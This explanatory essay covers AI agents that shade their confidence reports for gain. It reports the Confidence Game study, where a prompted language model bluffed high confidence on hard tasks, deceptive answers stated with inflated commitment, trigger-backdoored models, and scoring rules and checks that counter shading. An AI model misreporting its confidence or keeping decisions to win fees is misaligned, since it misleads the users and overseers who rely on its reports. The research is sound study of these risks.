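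Suppose an adviser knows a project's chance of success, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and wants the client to act on a figure 0.12 too high. If the client believed exact figures, the adviser would add 0.12 to each. If the client learned to subtract 0.12, the adviser would add 0.24, and so on. But two vaguer messages can stay credible. The adviser says either "below 0.26" or "above 0.26", and the client acts on the midpoint of the range, 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who knows the chance is exactly 0.26 would like the client to act on 0.38, which is equally far from both midpoints. The adviser therefore prefers the lower message when the chance is below 0.26 and the higher message when it is above 0.26, and gains nothing by lying.

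*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists how many ranges are possible in this version of the model: seven when the adviser's bias is 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. Each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so the messages are vaguest at the top of the scale. Once the bias reaches 0.25, only one range is possible and the adviser's messages carry no information.

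### The rules of the game

Arghal and colleagues apply this idea to an AI agent that earns a fee when a user delegates a task to it. Their user might be a software engineer who can either write each new feature herself or pass it to a coding agent. The game has two rounds, and each round goes as follows:

1. The agent learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, and so how likely it is to succeed.
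2. It reports high or low confidence.
3. The user either does the task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pays the agent to do it.
4. If she delegated, she sees whether the agent succeeded. If she did the task herself, she learns nothing about how the agent would have done.

The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most in fees over the two rounds. Agents also differ in ability, and high-ability agents find more of their tasks easy. The user cannot see either trait, so she starts with a belief about each and updates both as she learns more. The agent knows its exact chance of success, so miscalibration is not a factor in the game.

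A single observation can make the user more confident that an agent is honest but less confident that it has high ability. Suppose that high-ability agents find 80% of tasks easy and low-ability agents 40%, that the two types are equally common, and that strategic agents always report high confidence. A report of low confidence must then come from an honest agent. But it also shows that the task was hard, which happens more often with low-ability agents, so the user's estimate of the probability that this agent has high ability falls from 50% to 25%.

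### When a high report is worth acting on

To see how the user decides, suppose that a finished task is worth 10 to her, that doing it herself takes effort worth 5, and that the agent's fee is 2. These numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Doing the task herself leaves her with 5. Delegating to an agent that succeeds with probability p leaves her with 10p − 2 on average, which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.7. With a reward r, an effort e and a fee c, she should delegate when

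p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

This is the threshold rule in another form. An error loses the reward of 10, and doing the task herself costs her 3 more than paying the agent's fee.

Now suppose that the agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and that 60% of tasks are easy. If every report were honest, she would delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones herself. In the last round, however, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so it reports high confidence whatever the task. If h is the proportion of agents she believes to be honest, high reports come from all the easy tasks and from the hard tasks that strategic agents receive. The chance of success after a high report is therefore

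[0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4(1 − h) × 0.3] / [0.6 + 0.4(1 − h)],

which is at least 0.7 only when h is at least 0.25. If she believes that fewer than a quarter of agents are honest, she will ignore high reports and do everything herself, even though some of those reports are true.

An agent's ability can make up for its lack of honesty. If at least two-thirds of the tasks were easy, the average chance of success would be 0.7 or more, and she could delegate even to agents she knew were strategic. She would then be relying on their general competence, because she would learn nothing from their reports.

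### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

Arghal and colleagues prove that having a reputation to protect does not keep a strategic agent honest in the first round. Suppose the user expects every agent to tell the truth. She will take a high report as proof that the task was easy. Easy tasks fail 10% of the time whoever attempts them, so if the agent fails, she will blame bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and probably fail, without losing any trust.

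How often a strategic agent bluffs, meaning that it reports high confidence on a hard task, depends on whether the user would delegate to it again after a failure. With the numbers above, including the two levels of ability, a user who believed that at least 78% of agents were honest would delegate again after a failure, even if she knew that strategic agents always report high confidence. Bluffing then carries no risk, so strategic agents bluff on every hard task, however much they care about the next round.

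If she believes that between 25% and 78% of agents are honest, one failure can end her trust. Suppose she thinks that half are honest and the rest bluff every time. A failure lowers her belief that this agent is honest from 50% to 15%. She would then expect success after only 65% of its high reports, which is too low for her to delegate. A bluff therefore earns the agent one fee now but has a 70% chance of losing it the next one. Bluffing is worthwhile if the agent values the present fee at more than 70% of the next, so an agent that values the two equally still bluffs every time.

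A more patient agent bluffs only part of the time. If it bluffed on every hard task, failures would damage its reputation too much. But if it never bluffed, the user would again blame failures on bad luck, so bluffing would be safe. It therefore bluffs just often enough that a single failure leaves her undecided about delegating again. In this example, that means bluffing on 29% of hard tasks if she believes half of agents are honest, and 67% if she believes 70% are. Within this range, the more she trusts agents, the more often they can bluff.

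Arghal and colleagues also describe a user with so little trust that a high report loses it even when the agent succeeds. The agent can then collect only one of the two fees, so it always bluffs if it prefers the first and sometimes bluffs if it prefers the second. This case doesn't arise with the numbers used here.

Under-reporting can also benefit an agent, though only in odd circumstances. The user must regard a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Whatever the fee, the effort and the reward, this can happen only if she believes that fewer than half of agents are honest, because honest agents report all their easy tasks as easy. Strategic agents then report every easy task as hard to get the work. They also report some hard tasks as easy, because the user will usually turn those down and so never see the agent fail.

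### What a language model did in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told it whether its true chance of success was 85% or 15%. The user needed a 60% chance to make delegating worthwhile. They varied the user's beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability, and the weight the agent gave to the first round, which produced 100 situations. In each situation, they asked the model about each kind of task 20 times.

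The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete, so when it distorted its reports, it almost always overstated its confidence. It so rarely reported an easy task as hard that the experiment could not test the predictions about under-reporting.

The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. When the only equilibrium was to bluff every time and the agent put the most weight on the first round, it bluffed 72% of the time. Before each choice, the researchers had it estimate the payoff from each report. When the two estimates differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time, but its estimates were too pessimistic. In situations where the user was certain to act on a high report, the model put the chance that she would at 68% on average. When its reputation was safe whatever happened,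 it still expected less than half of the next fee.

The rate of bluffing depended on the prompt, ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions. The headline figure of 56%, the lowest, comes from the version in which the model had to write out the payoffs. The model bluffed on most hard tasks in every version, which matters more than the exact percentage.

### Real questions

In a further test, the model had to judge its own chance of success. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and stated its confidence, once with a plain prompt and once as an agent in the first round of the game. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers.

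| | Plain prompt | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or higher | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from lower accuracy, which the researchers could not explain. Accuracy fell by about the same amount when they shortened the game prompt, raised the limit on answer length, or removed the instruction to reason about the user. The game may have distracted the model, in which case most of the extra overconfidence was not shading.

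Stronger evidence is that the model's confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gap in average confidence between the two halved, so the reports were less useful for choosing which answers to accept. A user with a threshold of 0.80 could safely act on a report of 0.90 or more when the model had no stake, but not when it was playing the game. The scale's upper limit helps explain the loss. In the game, 56% of reports were exactly 1.0, and once an agent has raised its confidence in both a strong answer and a weak one to 1.0, a user can't tell them apart from the reports.

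### What the user loses

Some of the harm from strategic reports falls only on users who believe them, and some falls on everyone. In the earlier example, delegating an easy task leaves the user 2 better off than doing it herself, and delegating a hard one leaves her 4 worse off. With honest reports, she would gain 1.2 per task on average. The table shows what she gains in the last round, when strategic agents always report high.

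| Agents that are honest | Her gain if she believes every high report | Her gain if she knows how agents report | Loss that no user can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0% | −0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |

When half of the agents are honest, knowing that the others always report high doesn't help her, because high reports are still worth acting on and she can't tell the true ones from the bluffs. When no agents are honest, knowing this saves her 0.4, because she stops delegating. She still loses the other 1.2, because no agent tells her which tasks are easy.

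Arghal and colleagues made the same calculation for gpt-oss-120b's reports. A user who took those reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% came from destroyed information, which even a user who understood the agent's strategy could not recover. Teaching users to be sceptical would therefore repair less than a third of the loss. The share due to destroyed information rose from 59% when the user believed that 10% of agents were honest to 95% when she believed that 90% were.

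More capable agents reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. If every agent were strategic and had low ability, a trusting user would lose 562% of the possible gain, because she would keep paying for work that failed. If they all had high ability, she would still lose 36%. She would do better with no agent if fewer than 64% of these agents had high ability.

These welfare figures rest partly on the assumption that the model would always report high in the second round, as the theory predicts. The researchers measured its reports only in the first round, but about two-thirds of the trusting user's loss falls in the second. They also used the reports of an agent told it had high ability to represent agents of low ability. When they checked this in 20 situations, the low-ability agent bluffed 11 percentage points less often, so the figures somewhat overstate the harm.

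### How much the experiments show

The study is a preprint about a single model, and its user was simulated with equations. The simulated user updated its beliefs perfectly and never delegated a task just to find out how good the agent was, although a real user might well do so. Real users may also be either more or less forgiving of failures.

The limit of two rounds also matters, because the user never has more than one outcome to go on. In the illustration, an honest agent fails on 10% of the tasks for which it reports high confidence, while an agent that always reports high confidence fails on 34%. Over 20 delegated tasks, that is about two failures compared with seven, a difference most users would notice. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can stand for all later rounds, because what the agent expects to earn later depends only on its reputation, but this doesn't let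 the user learn from the outcomes of those rounds.

The most serious limitation is that the incentive came from the prompt. The researchers told the model that it was "STRATEGIC", that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff, so a model that bluffed was following instructions. The experiment shows that a language model can misreport its confidence for gain, and does so fairly sensibly, but not that a model would adopt this aim without being told to. Arghal and colleagues conclude that agents under such incentives are limited by their willingness to report their confidence, not by their ability to estimate it. In the main experiment this was true by design, because the researchers had given the model the correct estimate.

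Arghal and colleagues argue, reasonably, that an agent could acquire this aim even if its developer, who earns money when people use it, intends no deception. They cite earlier findings that training on human feedback can make models manipulative and sycophantic. A model that learned to please users in this way might also learn that confident answers please them more. The paper's own experiments involved no training, though, so whether this happens with confidence reports remains a conjecture.

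### When the agent already has the decision

In the Confidence Game, the user decides whether to delegate, so the agent has to persuade her. In the handover schemes, agents such as Friday and Claude Code choose when to ask. A self-interested agent with that choice doesn't need to make a false report, because it can keep the decision for itself.

An agent can leave the user worse off than having no agent if it has the authority to decide who does each task. In the illustration, a user who keeps that authority and knows that every agent is strategic does all the work herself, so she misses the gain of 1.2 per task but loses nothing more. Arghal and colleagues prove more generally that such a user never does worse than she would with no agent, as long as her beliefs about the agents are correct and she knows how they report. If the agent has the authority and keeps every task, she is 0.4 worse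 off per task than if she had done everything herself, however little she believes it. Her only protection is to take that authority away or restrict it in advance, as users of Electric Elves did.

An agent's choice to keep a decision or hand it over can also act as a report of its confidence. If people give more responsibility to agents that rarely ask for help, then keeping a hard decision has the same effect as reporting high confidence on a hard task, and the analysis of reputation applies again. However, as with the office agents, the fact that an agent makes too many decisions alone does not by itself show whether it overestimates its ability or gains from keeping control.

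### Uncertainty as a signal to the user

Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) look at the same relationship from the user's side in *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*. They argue that an AI system's uncertainty shapes how people come to rely on the system over time, so researchers should not treat it as just a label on the output. In their framework, an assistant gives a recommendation and signals how uncertain it is, and the user either accepts the recommendation or spends effort verifying it. The user learns which to do from the feedback and rewards that the interface attaches to each choice.

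They tested this in a pilot study with 180 people. Some participants learned after each item whether the assistant had been right, and were scored on how well they had decided. These participants verified more often than the others and accepted wrong recommendations without checking about half as often. In a game like Arghal and colleagues', such feedback would remove an important advantage for the agent, because the user would also learn about tasks she had not delegated.

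However, "strategic" here means that users adapt their behaviour to the signal, a narrower meaning than in the Confidence Game. The assistant in Doula and colleagues' study followed a fixed rule and gained nothing from being believed. The pilot therefore shows how to make people check more carefully, but not whether they could keep up with an agent that adapted its reports to their checking.

### Shading that nobody asked for

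It is hard to find evidence that language models adjust their stated confidence to their advantage without being told to, partly because they overstate it even when nothing is at stake. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right. In the mathematics test, gpt-oss-120b was overconfident by 0.096 before the game began. High confidence alone is therefore no sign of a motive, so a test must check whether stated confidence changes when something depends on it.

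There are hints that praise can affect how confident a model sounds. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), which is about a smaller model from the same family, notes that praising caution or confident brevity can change how many of a model's errors are hedged and how many are confidently wrong, even when the questions are equally hard. But such praise also tells the model what sort of answer the user would like, so the model may simply be obeying.

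*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question. The researchers asked models how likely each of their answers was to be correct ("belief") and how firmly they could defend it if challenged ("commitment"). They used two sets of scenarios that put a model under conflicting goals or outside pressure without asking it to say anything false. A second model judged whether each answer was deceptive. Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash gave deceptive answers in 19% to 57% of cases, depending on the model, the set of scenarios and which of two prompts the model received.

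For these deceptive answers, average commitment was higher than average belief in all eight comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.31. For the other answers, average commitment was always lower than average belief. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt without seeing any scores, they said in 78% of cases they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

The models put forward claims more firmly than they believed them, which looks like shading. But part of the gap has a simpler explanation. The researchers told the models to judge commitment by how coherent and persuasive an answer was, regardless of whether it was true, and someone can honestly say that a false claim would be easy to defend. The models also weren't told to deceive, but the scenarios gave them incentives to do so, such as commercial pressure.

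The reports of belief count against shading in the sense used here. When asked directly, the models mostly rated their deceptive answers as unlikely to be true. For Qwen, low belief separated deceptive answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.88 on one set of scenarios and 0.86 on the other. Even when Asad and colleagues told models to give a false answer and report the highest confidence they could justify, commitment rose sharply while belief hardly moved. The models gave misleading answers but did not extend the deception to their reports of belief. However, those reports had no consequences for the models' answers. If a supervisor used them to decide which answers to block, a model trying to get its answers through would have a reason to report higher belief.

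Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested a case in which the report did affect what the model gained. They had eight language models play the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game, and told each model the true value, its bias and the payoff rule. The models stated the true value plus their bias, and almost never gave vague ranges. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of their figures were within 0.002 of that sum. The models behaved almost the same whether the prompt told them to maximise their payoff or stressed honesty.

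By the definition used here, this is shading, because the models changed their figures for gain. But the change was so regular that anyone who knew the bias could subtract it out, and the models gained nothing from it. It would mislead only a client who didn't know the adviser was biased. The models could apparently have done better. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the best equilibrium contained, those with extended reasoning named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model. Without that hint, they did not use the strategy.

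The two games give different results largely because they reward different things. The adviser wants the client to act on a figure slightly above the truth, and loses if the client acts on one that is too high. The agent in the Confidence Game gains whenever the user delegates to it and never wants the user to rate its chances in the current round lower, so it has no reason to limit its exaggeration. In the main experiment it also had only two reports to choose from, and a bluff on a hard task looked exactly like an honest report on an easy one. An agent that earns a fee for each task it is given is closer to the agent in the Confidence Game.

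Training might produce the same effect without any instruction in the prompt. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical answers, none of which contained a confidence report or an instruction to deceive. On scenarios not used in training, the model's commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.10, while its belief that they were true stayed almost the same.

Other training changed the belief as well. The researchers also examined models trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant detail, such as a woman's name. In two of these models, average belief in the false answers was about 0.85, and in one of them neither belief nor commitment could distinguish false answers from true ones. An agent rewarded in training whenever a user delegated to it might likewise come to raise its estimate of itself rather than learn to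 exaggerate, and removing the reward would not restore the old estimate.

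## Rewarding honest confidence reports

In the Confidence Game, the agent collects the same fee whether or not its report is honest. Someone who controls the agent's rewards can change this by making them depend on how well its reports match what happens. Statisticians call a formula that turns a report and an outcome into a reward or penalty a scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if the agent never expects a better score from misreporting its estimate than from reporting it truthfully, and strictly proper if it always expects a worse score from misreporting.

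### The quadratic score

The quadratic score, or Brier score, is the most familiar strictly proper rule. An agent that reports confidence q loses K(1 − q)² if it succeeds and Kq² if it fails, where K sets the weight of the score. If its true chance of success is p, it expects to lose

pK(1 − q)² + (1 − p)Kq² = K(q − p)² + Kp(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so a false report adds K(q − p)² to the expected penalty. With K = 100 and a true chance of 0.80, the expected penalty is 16 if the agent reports 0.80, 17 if it reports 0.90 and 20 if it reports 1.00.

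Without the squares, the same agent would exaggerate its confidence. If the penalty were 100 times the plain difference between the report and the outcome (counting success as 1 and failure as 0), the agent would expect to lose 32 by reporting 0.80 but only 20 by reporting 1.00.

A proper scoring rule gives the agent a reason to report its own estimate of its confidence, even if that estimate is wrong. It corrects miscalibration only if the agent learns from the penalties it receives.

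### When the report decides who acts

Now suppose the agent also gains B whenever it acts alone, and a person lets it act if it reports confidence of at least t. The calculation here is an illustration. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses a more general version of the problem.

An agent with a true chance below t can report honestly and hand over, or report exactly t and act. Reporting t adds K(t − p)² to its expected penalty and gains it B. It therefore inflates its report when K(t − p)² < B, or equivalently when

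p > t − √(B/K).

With B = 1, K = 100 and a threshold of 0.90, the square root of B/K is 0.10, so every agent whose confidence is between 0.80 and 0.90 reports 0.90. An agent with confidence 0.79 reports 0.79, because reporting 0.90 would add 1.21 to its penalty for a gain of 1. Agents above 0.90 can already act, so they gain nothing by misreporting.

A person who knows the stake can restore the right decisions by raising the threshold to 1.00. Only agents with a true chance above 0.90 then gain by reporting 1.00.

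| True chance | Report when the threshold is 0.90 | Acts? | Report when the threshold is 1.00 | Acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | No | 0.75 | No |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | Yes, wrongly | 0.85 | No |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a raised threshold of this kind sorts agents perfectly under every strictly proper score, as long as the stake is not too large. The person needs to know the scoring rule, the stake relative to the weight of the score, and the chance of success at which acting becomes worthwhile, but not how many agents are good or bad. The square-root formula holds only for quadratic scores.

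The reports remain false, which matters if anyone wants to use them for another purpose. An agent at 0.91 and one at 0.99 both report 1.00, so a person with a more serious task that requires 0.97 can't tell which to trust. She could keep the information by letting each agent act with a probability equal to its report. Under the quadratic score, nearly every agent would then add the same B/(2K), here 0.005, to its confidence, and she could subtract it. But she would also let agents with even odds of being right act about half the time. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this conflict is unavoidable, because any rule that sorts agents perfectly gives some of them a reason to inflate their reports.

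A higher threshold also can't do more than it does in this example, since nobody can report more than 1.00. If the stake were 2, agents with confidence above about 0.86 would report 1.00 and act. The person could double K. Alternatively, she could let agents that report 1.00 act only half the time, which would bring their expected gain back to 1, but she would then have to make half of the decisions that the agent should have made.

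### When the stake is unknown

If the person sets the threshold at 1.00 because she believes the stake is 1, every agent whose actual confidence is above 0.80 will act if the stake is really 4, but only those above 0.95 will act if it is really 0.25. When stakes differ between agents, no single threshold works. An agent with no stake reports honestly, so a threshold of 1.00 would stop it from acting unless it was certain of success. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 would let agents with a stake of 1 act when their actual confidence is 0.80 or above.

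The reports may reveal the stake. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that agents inflating their reports all give the same figure, which creates a spike that honest reports would not produce. In the example with a threshold of 0.90, many reports would be exactly 0.90 and none would lie between 0.80 and 0.90. With K = 100, this gap of 0.10 implies a stake of 1.

Moving the threshold would help to separate shading from miscalibration. If the gap moves with the threshold, the agents are responding to what they gain, because a steady error in their estimates would not depend on the threshold. This test requires many reports from agents with similar stakes. Gaps would also appear if a language model stated only round figures.

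### Deducting the stake

The person can cancel the agent's stake in the decision instead of moving the threshold. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in a park or rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster by a proper score and deducting whatever he gains from the mayor's decision. He proves that a payment rule makes honesty optimal only if it has this form.

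In the earlier example, the person would deduct 1 from the agent's reward each time it acted alone. The agent would then report honestly, and the threshold could stay at 0.90. The agent wouldn't need to know the threshold in advance, as long as it trusted the person to make the right deduction. Keeping the threshold secret without a deduction reduces the incentive to misreport but does not remove it.

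If the person charges only 0.75, a stake of 0.25 remains, and agents with confidence above 0.85 inflate their reports. If she charges 1.25, agents with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 report slightly less than 0.90 to avoid acting. Boutilier shows that these errors have limited effects. If the person knows each possible gain to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The misreports that change a decision also occur near the threshold, where both decisions are almost equally good. When an error loses 100 and a question loses 10, as in the first section, letting an agent with confidence 0.85 act loses only 5 more on average than asking.

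A rough estimate of the stake may therefore be enough for a human expert, whose financial interests others can investigate. It is harder to estimate how much a language model gains from acting if training accidentally gave it a motive to act. Lovén and Tarkoma assume that the person can't deduct the stake at all, so they adjust the approval rule instead.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When an agent reports low confidence and hands over control, the person often doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded, so they have no outcome to compare the report with. A rain forecast is easier to check, because a mayor who moves a ceremony indoors still finds out whether it rained.

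Suppose she scores only the decisions that the agent makes alone, still with K = 100 and a stake of 1. If an agent with a 95% chance of success reports that chance honestly and acts, it expects a penalty of 100 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75, which is more than it gains from acting. It therefore reports low confidence and hands over the decision. Only agents with a chance of success above about 99% would act, so a penalty meant to discourage overconfidence would make agents extremely cautious.

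She could correct this with a fixed payment of 8 for each decision the agent makes alone. An agent at exactly 0.90 expects a penalty of 9, which the payment and its stake of 1 just cover. Agents above 0.90 now gain by acting and reporting honestly, while agents below it expect to lose by acting, whatever they report. The decisions are right again, provided she knows the stake. But an agent that hands over earns nothing whatever it reports, so it has no reason to report a chance of 0.20 differently from one of 0.85. That matters if the person becomes busy after the report and wants to return the more promising cases to the agent.

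The problem is worse when the person uses forecasts to choose between several uncertain actions. Suppose an agent knows that one repair has a 60% chance of working and another has a 5% chance. It doesn't care which one the person tries, but she will score its forecast for the one she chooses. Its expected penalty is 24 for the first repair and 4.75 for the second, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict. It does better by claiming that the first repair has a 1% chance, so that she tries the second.

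Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), they showed that if someone always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all actions alike can reliably lead them to the action that is actually best. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that an ordinary proper score fails here because only one action's outcome can be observed. Chen and co-authors (2014) identified the decision rules that preserve a strict incentive to be honest. Lovén and Tarkoma describe these as the rules that give every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts.

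An agent that decides when to hand over control can have two problems at once. It may gain from the decision, and only the chosen action may have a visible outcome. Boutilier deals with the first problem alone, since his expert gains from the decision but the outcome is always visible. Othman and Sandholm deal with the second alone, since their forecasters gain nothing from the decision itself.

*Joint Scoring Rules* avoids the 2010 result by having at least two forecasters compete, so that one gains exactly what the other loses. The decision-maker considers the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action whose forecast is best. In the repair example, a rival could report the first repair's true 60% chance, which would make the person try it, and then outscore the agent that had claimed 1%. But the forecasters compete only over scores, so two agents that both gained from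 acting alone would still share an interest in reporting high confidence.

### Random checks

If every action must have some chance of being chosen, the person should sometimes check a low report by letting the agent act anyway. Suppose again that an error loses 100 and a question loses 10. Letting an agent with a 50% chance of success act loses 50 on average, which is 40 more than asking. Checking 5% of such handovers adds an average loss of 2 per handover. Checks lose much less near the threshold. With an 85% chance of success, a check loses only 5 more than asking. A small error in the report is also most likely to change the decision near the threshold.

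Rare checks need larger penalties. If the person checks 5% of handovers, she has to raise K from 100 to 2,000 in those cases to keep the expected penalty for a false report the same. An agent that honestly reports 0.85 and then fails a check loses 1,445 instead of 72. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) makes the same point about markets that use forecasts to choose actions. When inferior actions have a small chance of being chosen, rewards vary widely and the decision-maker risks large losses.

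Checks also help the person measure how accurate the agent's reports are, but this takes many outcomes. Lovén and Tarkoma note that the number needed to detect an inflation grows with the inverse square of its size, so it is on the order of 100 for an inflation of 0.10 and 10,000 for one of 0.01. The same is true of reports that are too low. At a checking rate of 5%, 100 checks take 2,000 handovers. If each check costs 40, 100 checks cost 4,000, as much as asking 400 questions.

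Some decisions, such as whether a car should pass a school bus, are too dangerous to hand back to the agent just to test whether its doubts were justified. In these cases, the agent can record what it would have done while the person's decision stands. This works well when the outcome doesn't depend on who decides, as with the Friday agent's forecasts of when its user would arrive. A programming agent can also finish a task in a separate copy of the code while the programmer writes her own version, and the only extra resource this uses is computing time. But if the person treats her own decision as the correct answer, the agent loses points for disagreeing with her when she is wrong, and may learn to predict her decisions instead of the right ones.

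### Training language models with scores

Researchers have used proper scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Ordinary training of this kind gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a quadratic penalty:

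reward = 1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is correct, and −q² if it is wrong.

Both parts are necessary because, with the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. With both parts, a model that accurately reports its chance p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so answers that are more likely to be right always earn more. A logarithmic penalty would not guarantee this because it has no upper limit. A model that accurately reports a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so it would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

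*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a logarithmic score but avoided this problem by fixing the answer before the model stated its confidence from 0 to 10. Training applied the reward only to the confidence figure, so the model could not improve its score by changing the answer.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, which Damani and colleagues trained with the quadratic penalty, and Llama 3 8B, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained with the logarithmic score. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

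| Training score and test | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Quadratic, six unfamiliar sets of questions | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Logarithmic, TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Logarithmic, medical questions | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Logarithmic, common-sense questions | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

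Both methods nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, without making the answers noticeably less accurate. They also improved discrimination, which external recalibration could not have done. Ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA left a calibration error of 0.37 on the same kind of question and raised it from 0.40 to 0.46 on unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC was 0.50 on both.

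Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less than training it with the penalty. When Damani and colleagues gave the ordinarily trained model the same instructions for analysing its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The gains were less reliable on unfamiliar questions. An average error of 0.21 is large enough to move many cases across a threshold of 0.90. Damani and colleagues also found that their model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. Both groups trained fairly small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on questions with answers that a program could check. Every answer received a score, so neither group had to deal with unseen outcomes. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same quadratic penalty and has the model give a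 second confidence report, about its reasoning.

In OpenAI's work on confessions, from December 2025, a model gives its main answer and then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this confession only for honesty, regardless of the reward for the main answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the answer's reward. The confession is mainly about the model's conduct rather than its chance of being right, so it complements a calibrated confidence report but can't replace one.

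### Adding a stake to the training

None of these training methods gave the model a stake in a decision. In the two studies of confidence, the model's stated confidence affected its score but not whether anyone used the answer. The results therefore show that scoring can reduce miscalibration, but not that it can prevent a model from shading its confidence reports when it has a stake in the decision.

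The stake formula suggests that a small incentive could undo the effect. In RLCR, K is 1 and a correct answer earns 1 point. If the model also earned a bonus B of 0.01 points, 1% of the reward for a correct answer, whenever it reported a confidence of at least 0.90, √(B/K) would again be 0.10. The model would then do best to report 0.90 whenever its true chance of being correct was between 0.80 and 0.90.

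A developer could accidentally create a much larger stake. Suppose a model gets the point for a correct answer only if it acts alone, but its confidence is scored either way. If its true chance of being correct is p, acting adds p to its expected score, while inflating its report to 0.90 lowers that score by (0.90 − p)². The model gains by inflating whenever p is above about 0.33. To avoid this, the developer would also have to reward good handovers.

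These calculations describe a model that has fully adapted to its rewards. A model trained without a stake may keep reporting honestly when its confidence later decides who acts. Arghal and colleagues gave a model a stake through the prompt, but they had not trained it with a proper score. One test would be to put a model trained with RLCR into the Confidence Game and compare its reports there with those it gives outside the game.

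A habit of reporting confidence honestly might not last through further training. If a developer later rewards the model whenever users accept its answers, and users accept confident answers more often, the model can again gain reward by overstating its confidence. The developer would then have to keep scoring the confidence reports as part of the reward, with enough weight that inflating them doesn't increase the total.
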